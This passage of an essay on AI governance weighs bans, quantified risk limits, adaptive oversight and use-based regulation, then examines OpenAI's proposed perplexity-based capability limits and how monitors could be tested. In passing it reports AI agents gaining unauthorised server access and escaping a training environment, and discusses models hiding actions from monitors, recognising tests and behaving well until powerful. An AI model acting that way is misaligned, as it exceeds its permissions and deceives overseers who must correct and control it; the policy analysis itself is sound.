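If the disaster would cost £100bn, the expected loss could be anything up to £300m. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 0.01%, and the tests cannot show whether it is. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The system stays off the market if the developer must show that the chance is below 0.01%, but goes on sale if the regulator must show that it is higher.

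American law applies both rules to things people swallow. Drug companies bear the burden of proof for medicines, as with thalidomide, but the FDA has to show that a dietary supplement is dangerous before banning it. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant in slimming pills, in 1997, but did not ban the supplements until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The drug rule would probably have kept ephedra pills off the market, along with many harmless supplements whose makers could not afford trials.

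Each of the four main positions on AI adds its own two premises to the lack of a proof.

| Conclusion | Who must show what | How bad the worst case is |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build superintelligence | Developers must first show that people can control it | Everyone dies, and nobody gets a second try |
| Require a quantified guarantee | Developers must show that the risk is below a set limit | Everyone dies, but developers may be able to show that this is very unlikely |
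| Release under adaptive oversight | Developers must show adequate safeguards, and regulators change the rules as they learn | A catastrophe, but probably with warnings first |
| Regulate uses and build resilience | Anyone who wants to restrict AI development must show that this would help | Serious harm, but of kinds that society can survive |

### Not building it

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that nobody should develop superintelligence without proof that people can control it. He doubts such a proof is possible.

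Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a ban for a different reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so a superintelligence would probably have aims that nobody chose. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and correcting them, but a superintelligence's first serious failure would leave nobody to correct it. This argument does not depend on an impossibility theorem, and they accept that people who understood AI much better might one day succeed.

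The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scientists can reach a consensus without a proof. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had already caused about 100,000 times as many such collisions on Earth as the LHC's complete programme would. Most experts found this convincing, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

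Critics of a ban doubt that anyone could enforce it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever point out in *governance of superintelligence* that building superintelligence gets cheaper every year and that more and more people are trying. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a ban that only careful developers obeyed could still make things worse.

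Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Countries could agree by treaty to count and inspect the chips, and back the treaty with force if necessary. This is plausible for current training methods, but becomes harder if researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict such research.

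Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* proposes banning only systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers could keep building narrow tools, passive systems that answer questions, and general systems at human level. But to enforce the ban, inspectors would need tests that show when a system is approaching the forbidden level and that a capable model could not fool.

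In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports not building superintelligence. He argues that every other plan he knows of either ends with AIs in charge or is at least as dangerous. This argument fails if he has overlooked a better plan, and he says he would welcome one.

### A numerical limit on the risk

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark would let developers build advanced AI once those developers can show that the risk is low enough. Russell compares this with nuclear power, where operators have to calculate the chance of a meltdown and show that it is tiny. The limit for AI would have to be much stricter, because even a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

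Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, and he cites the first atomic bomb as a precedent. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton's colleagues could work from the known physics of nuclear reactions, but nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

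Experience with reactors shows how far such a number can be from the truth. In 1975 an American study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five major core melts, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That rate, one in 4,000, is five times Rasmussen's estimate. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American designs. But the three Fukushima reactors failed together after a single tsunami, and shared causes like this are easy to underestimate.

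Supporters of quantified guarantees can reply that the study was useful even though its risk estimate was too low. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than a large pipe burst, which had worried designers most. Four years later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Likewise, an AI developer who has to calculate a risk must list the ways the system could fail, and a regulator can then check the list for omissions.

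*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) goes further than a numerical limit and concludes that engineers should design any system containing an AI agent so that they can prove it safe before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. It acknowledges that the proof is worth little if the mathematical definition of safety is inadequate. The symbols in the title refer to an asymmetry like the one in the halting problem.

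*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a certificate can create trust that the system does not deserve. It also points out that whoever writes the specification decides what the agent may do, and that a specification based on company policy may protect the company at its users' expense. For example, an airline could prove that its agent never pays a refund that company policy forbids, even if the passenger has a legal right to it.

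### Releasing AI under supervision

Haider is unusual in arguing for monitoring and human review directly from impossibility theorems. Most people who recommend them start from the fact that AI is hard to predict. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with epidemics and financial markets, in which a small fault can spread quickly through connected parts. A government that closes its borders early in an epidemic knows little about the disease, but if it waits until it knows more, closing them achieves less. The paper therefore recommends that regulators act early on incomplete evidence and change the rules as they learn more.

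Developers tend to stress learning from deployment more than early action. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company learns from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Iterative deployment also works badly if a model behaves well until it has enough power to do serious harm, because developers would then draw the wrong lesson from the early releases.

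Amodei wants to slow down. He thinks people can never reduce the risk from AI to zero but can make it very small, and he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has started with a voluntary rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

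Amodei would prefer a delay of at least 60 days. A 14-day delay stops a new model from immediately improving its successor, but evaluators may need longer to find a well-hidden fault. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI just testing the system that monitors its agents.

Adaptive rules can also become weaker. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, 15 months after it was issued. Kolt and colleagues observe that the main AI frameworks allow for changes but do not specify what information should prompt them. They do not necessarily see this as a defect, since nobody can write a detailed rule for every surprise. But a regulator under pressure from industry can always put off a change by waiting for more evidence. Legislators could guard against this by keeping most rules flexible and fixing a few triggers in advance, such as an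 automatic halt to training after an agent escapes from a test environment.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the premise that superintelligence is likely to escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because people and organisations had to adapt to them. They expect AI to spread slowly too, leaving people time to notice problems and respond.

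Narayanan and Kapoor think that efforts to make the model itself safe are often misplaced. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email service can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Even a proof that the model meets its specification would therefore do little to prevent fraud. They favour rules for particular uses of AI, as well as resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, because this would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

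Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest in its premise about the worst case. Email filters and backup systems can help society recover from some harms, but not from extinction. AI progress may also leave less time to adapt than they expect. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that by one measure OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025.

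Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that being capable is different from having power, which people still have to give to AI. OpenAI's agents did gain access to Hugging Face's servers without permission, but they exploited weak security, which resilience is meant to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, and argue that resilience is useful whichever view of AI is right. That is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it does not show that resilience is enough. ARIA, which takes the worst case seriously, has also moved toward resilience.

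### What the lack of a proof can justify

A common objection to proposals for a ban is that nobody has proved bridges or aspirin safe, so AI should not need a proof either. This refutes the argument that anything without a proof of safety should be illegal. It does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also claim that an AI failure would be total and final, which would leave no chance to learn from it as engineers do when a bridge collapses.

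Another objection is that requiring proof amounts to a ban, but that depends on whether any system could meet the requirement. Requiring a proof of safety for a whole large language model would, for now, ban all such models. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds another proof that no universal verifier exists, but it recommends attaching a separate certificate to each action. A rule requiring these certificates would still allow every action that had one.

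Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence and said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This is a fair description if developers could one day meet that requirement. Someone who thinks they never could, as Yampolskiy does, is asking for a permanent ban and should say so. Legislators could ask anyone who proposes a standard to describe a system that would meet it.

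The opposite mistake is to treat the impossibility of proof as an excuse for weak rules. American regulators set the goal for Giardia, a parasite in drinking water, at zero. No water company can guarantee that, so the binding rule for supplies from rivers and lakes is to remove or kill at least 99.9% of the parasites. An AI law could likewise set a goal that nobody can prove has been met, while enforcing a standard that inspectors can check.

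Existing AI rules often state a goal without a standard for meeting it, as Seth and Sankarapu note of the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements. Companies' own policies can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to release systems only if its safeguards "have proven effective". The developer offered no proof that its safeguards were sufficient and scored 10% on that criterion. It did not mention outside verification and scored 0% for it.

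### How much evidence a rule needs

A regulator who wants to restrict AI usually cannot prove that it is dangerous, and some people argue that governments should therefore wait. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published the essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to this kind of argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect some risks.

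One reason is that the available evidence is a biased sample. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish, and researchers find familiar, measurable harms easier to study than new ones. Casper and his co-authors also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models, giving independent assessors access, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A government can justify such rules without first showing that AI is dangerous, because the rules cost much less than a ban and help it find out whether AI is dangerous.

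The example of the £100bn disaster shows what such evidence could be worth. Suppose a regulator thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3%. The expected loss is £150m, far more than the £10m benefit, so the regulator should refuse the release. If a study could reveal which figure is right, there would be a 50% chance that the regulator could allow the release and gain £10m. The study is therefore worth up to £5m, even though nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

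Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy in 2024, also want governments to help produce evidence, so the two groups are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree about what governments should do before the evidence is available, and disclosure rules do not settle that. It makes sense to require less evidence for a measure that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, such as a short delay, than for a permanent ban. But governments may also need to act on weak evidence when waiting would make the harm permanent.

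### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

The latest proposal in this dispute is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

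This puts the burden of proof on developers but leaves most of the details open. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

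The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means better prediction. At a score of 0.7, the model typically gives the right piece a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects models that score between about 0.68 and 0.70 to have "further transformative capabilities", though he does not know what they will be.

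On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it measures them before reinforcement learning, in which they learn to solve problems and write code. It is easy to game. And a limit on perplexity would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

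OpenAI's own scores support the first of these points. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and is far more capable. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's score, they could still have built GPT-5.2.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, as David Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is −140 for both. If one divides the passage into 140 pieces and the other into 200, they score 1.0 and 0.7. Companies could correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of the number of pieces. They would also need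 a shared test text that none of their models had seen, whereas OpenAI used its own code.

Even a good measure might leave little time to prepare. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken eleven months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one.

### What a developer would have to show

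A safety case could serve as the demonstration that Altman and Brockman want. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which developers submit a safety case for a particular use, such as internal AI research, and an international body approves or rejects it. Approval for internal research would not allow the company to sell the model to the public. Developers would have to pay for experiments and monitoring and give up some profitable uses, so they would be tempted to cut corners unless someone checked.

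Altman and Brockman suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Outsiders can measure part of this. Suppose the companies agree beforehand that their monitors must catch at least 99% of an agent's attempts to act without permission, and an outside team stages 300 attempts. If the monitors catch them all, the 3/n rule gives about 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of attempts like these.

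But a more capable model might hide its actions better than the outside team can. The company also has to pass the test before it trains the model that crosses the limit, so nobody can test that model yet. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become less effective as models approach the limit, and expects models to get better at recognising tests. Evidence from existing models will therefore be weakest near the limit, where companies need it most. Smaller steps between limits would help because each new model would differ less from those already studied.

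In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right and the companies insist on strong evidence, they will have to stop at the first limit, and the proposal becomes a ban on anything more capable. If they accept weaker evidence, the proposal becomes a form of adaptive oversight.

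Who judges a system therefore matters as much as the standard they apply. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the AI industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race its chief executive wanted to slow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so it does not solve this problem. A company that has spent billions of dollars preparing to train its next model will find it hard to judge an ambiguous test result impartially. An agreement would need to give that judgment to someone else and require the company to wait while the result remains unclear.
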